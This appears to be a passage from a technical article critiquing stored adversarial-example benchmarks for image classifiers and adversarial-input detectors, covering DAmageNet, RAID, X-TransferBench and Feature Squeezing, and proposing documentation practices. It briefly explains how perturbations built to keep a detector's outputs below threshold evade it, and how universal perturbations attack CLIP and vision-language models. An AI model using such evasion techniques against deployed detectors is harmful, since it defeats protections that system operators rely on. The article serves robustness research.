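If the images had only their target labels, the labels would match SqueezeNet's predictions on 61% of the images and MobileNet's on 1.7%. A target label describes one model's prediction, so it stops being useful if people keep using the images after that model is retired. The original label stays correct as long as the patch doesn't hide the object.

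MobileNet's 54.1% also doesn't show that it resists patches. These patches weren't optimised against it, and a patch that was might do as much damage as these did to SqueezeNet. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark gives only an approximate first evaluation and that attacking the model directly is more accurate. Some of MobileNet's lost accuracy may also come from the patches simply covering important parts of the photographs, as any pasted square can, so Pintor and colleagues tested random patches too.

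*DAmageNet* contains images with small perturbations spread over the whole picture. Its builders call the dataset "universal" because the images fool many models, though each image has its own perturbation. In both versions of the dataset, every image has the correct class label.

Chen, He and colleagues (2020) describe the second version in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*. They perturbed all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, computing the perturbations against VGG-19, and kept every image. Their attack mainly targets the network's heat map, which shows how much each pixel contributes to a class's score. It weakens the map for the correct class relative to the map for the runner-up class. Each of the 13 undefended networks they tested misclassified more than 86% of the images.

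The first version, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *DAmageNet*, contains 96,020 images. The paper doesn't explain how the builders made or chose them, but the error rates are a clue. Five of the 15 networks have an error rate of 100.0% to one decimal place, so each classified at most 48 images correctly. The five have quite different designs, and networks closely related to some of them did noticeably better. For example, DenseNet-121 has an error rate of 100.0%, while DenseNet-169 has one of 94.3%.

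| Network | Error, 2019 version | Error, 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 100.0% | 96.1% |
| Xception | 100.0% | 90.6% |
| NASNet-Large | 100.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 96.7% | 89.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.5% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 84.6% | 88.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.8% | 86.8% |

The average distortion nearly doubled between the versions, from 3.8 to 7.2 levels out of 255, and the error rates of the three ResNets rose, as expected. But the error rates of DenseNet-121, Xception and NASNet-Large fell. The simplest explanation is that the builders used these networks to make or filter the 2019 images. Inception-v3's error rate also fell, perhaps because it resembles Inception-v4, another of the five networks with identical scores. The 2019 paper states that the builders did not access the tested networks when they generated the images, which is hard to reconcile with those identical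 scores.

### How filtering on old models distorts new results

If a benchmark's builders keep only the images that fool an old model, that model scores 0% by construction. A new model will almost certainly do better, even if it is no more robust.

Suppose an old and a new model each misclassify 600 of the same 1,000 perturbed images. The test set's builders keep only the 600 that fool the old model. The new model misclassifies 420 of these and 180 of the 400 they discarded.

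| | Old model's accuracy | New model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 perturbed images | 40% | 40% |
| The 600 that fooled the old model | 0% | 30% |

Filtering makes the new model appear 30 points more robust than the old one, though the two do equally well on the full set. It also lowers the new model's measured accuracy to 30%, because images that fool one model are more likely to fool another.

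Even a score of 40% is little evidence of how well the new model would withstand an attack computed for it. If the model is undefended, a per-input attack at an ordinary budget would reduce its accuracy to nearly zero. Stored images can therefore show that a model is vulnerable, but a high score on them doesn't show that it is robust. In Chen and colleagues' 2020 tests, a defended network with layers that remove noise from its internal features had an error rate of 32.2% on clean images and 35.4% on *DAmageNet*. The network is clearly less sensitive to perturbations made for VGG-19, but a direct attack would probably cause many more errors.

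Stored benchmarks have since spread to newer kinds of model, including detectors of AI-generated images. *RAID* (2025) tests these detectors with images from four text-to-image models, perturbed to fool several detectors at once. The perturbed images transferred well to seven different detectors. RAID's builders call the benchmark a worst case, but that can be true only for detectors that the stored images fool about as well as a direct attack would.

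*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) provides X-TransferBench, a collection that stores universal perturbations instead of images. It includes targeted and untargeted perturbations for testing CLIP image encoders and vision-language models, and a user can add one to any picture with three lines of code. This avoids having to choose which images to keep, because users supply their own and see every failure, but the perturbations will still become outdated.

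How well a stored benchmark works for future models depends partly on which source models were used to compute its attacks. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue that nobody can cover every possible transferred attack. They recommend computing attacks on at least one source model that resembles the tested model and at least one that doesn't. They measure resemblance by how similarly two networks respond internally to the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 with one another, so Cox and Bunzel suggest treating pairs above about 0.55 as similar and pairs below about 0.35 as dissimilar. The paper doesn't test whether choosing source models this way predicts real attacks better than choosing them at random.

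The results should exclude the source models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which studies transfer to 98 undefended and 92 defended models, excludes them because attacking a model with its own perturbations doesn't test transfer.

### Clean or adversarial?

Some test sets are meant for detectors, programs that try to tell perturbed inputs from clean ones before a classifier acts on them. Each input is labelled "clean" or "adversarial", and it is unclear which label a failed attack should get, because the image is perturbed but the classifier still gets it right.

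*Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes a detector that simplifies each image, for instance by reducing the number of colour levels or by smoothing, and runs the classifier on both versions. If the two outputs differ by more than a threshold, it flags the image. A successful perturbation often stops working after the simplification, so the output changes sharply. When an attack has failed, there may be no error to undo, and the outputs may differ too little for the detector to flag the image.

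The study therefore distinguishes successful from failed adversarial examples. It counts a targeted attack as successful only if the classifier predicts the target, which leaves an intermediate group of inputs that are misclassified as something else. JSMA, a targeted attack, changes a small number of pixels by large amounts. When it was applied to 100 handwritten digits, with the class the model gave the lowest probability as the target, 48 received the target label, 40 kept their correct label and 12 received another wrong label.

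Suppose a detector flags 95% of the first group, 10% of the digits that kept their correct label, 80% of the last group, and 5% of 100 clean digits. These rates are invented.

| Treatment of the 100 perturbed digits | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 48 with the target label count as adversarial; drop the rest | 95% | 5% |
| All 60 misclassified digits count as adversarial; drop the rest | 92% | 5% |
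| All 60 misclassified digits count as adversarial; label the rest clean | 92% | 6.4% |
| All 100 count as adversarial | 59% | 5% |

The same detector catches 95% or 59% of attacks, depending on how failed attacks are labelled. The difference shrinks as attacks succeed more often. On CIFAR-10, 9 of the 11 attacks in *Feature Squeezing* succeeded at least 98% of the time, so the labelling of failures would barely matter. It would matter a lot for universal perturbations, which often fail.

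Whether to label failed attacks as adversarial depends on what the detector is for. A detector that only has to prevent wrong classifications can miss them without harm. But if it has to reveal that someone is attacking the system, all perturbed images should count as adversarial, because a failed attempt is as much evidence of an attack as a successful one.

Labelling failed attacks as clean is especially risky when the perturbation is universal and the dataset is also used to train the detector, because the same pattern then appears under both labels. Training then penalises the detector for flagging the pattern on images where the attack failed, so it has to learn something about the photograph or the classifier instead.

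Sample size and attack settings also affect the reported rates. *Feature Squeezing* used the first 100 correctly classified images from each dataset because some attacks took up to 16 minutes per image. With 100 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The study also adjusted the attacks to produce confident wrong predictions where possible, so its detection rates may not hold for attacks that barely succeed.

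The balance between clean and adversarial images also matters. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that the detector reached 99.74% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each. If it makes errors equally often on both kinds, it wrongly flags 0.26% of clean images. In a system where one input in 10,000 is adversarial, that would mean about 26 false alarms for every real attack.

That accuracy also applies only to attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. *Adversarial Example Defenses* constructs perturbations that the classifier labels the same way before and after simplification, which keeps the difference below the detector's threshold. A stored set of older attacks can't reveal this weakness, however its failures are labelled.

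### What the documentation should record

Most of these problems become manageable if the builder stores every attempt, including the failures, and keeps the facts about each image separate from any decision about its label. For a photograph of a dog that an attack aimed at "bird" turned into a "cat", the record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Unperturbed image | File name in the original dataset |
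| Original label | Dog |
| Target label | Bird |
| Source model's prediction before the attack | Dog, probability 0.81 |
| Source model's prediction after the attack | Cat, probability 0.47 |
| Perturbation | Universal, number 17; this image was not in its base set |
| Size of the perturbation | ℓ2 norm 6.0, budget 6.0 |
| Attempts | One target, one random start |

Users can then choose the rule that suits their purpose. Someone training a model on target labels can drop this image, someone testing robustness can use the original label, and someone testing a detector can decide whether a dog classified as a cat counts as a successful attack when the target was "bird". The link to the unperturbed image also lets users test whether the choice of photographs alone carries information about the labels. *DAmageNet* does provide this link, since its images keep the file names or index numbers of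 their originals.

The record should include the number of attempts, because retrying with new targets, as Ozbulak and colleagues did, favours classes that are easy to reach. For a universal perturbation, it should also include whether the image was in the base set, since success rates on a small base set can be much higher than on new images.

For the dataset as a whole, the documentation should identify the source models precisely enough for others to run them, down to the weights, because two networks of the same design can fail on different images. It should also give the attack's settings, the success rate for every combination of original and target class, and the number of images left after each step of selection. Ozbulak and colleagues report starting with 50,000 validation images, keeping the 19,025 that all seven models classify correctly, and using 1,000 per sample, so a reader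 can see how selective the test was. The 2019 version of *DAmageNet* gives only the final count of 96,020, so a reader can't tell whether its error rates of 100.0% reflect a powerful attack or filtering of the images.
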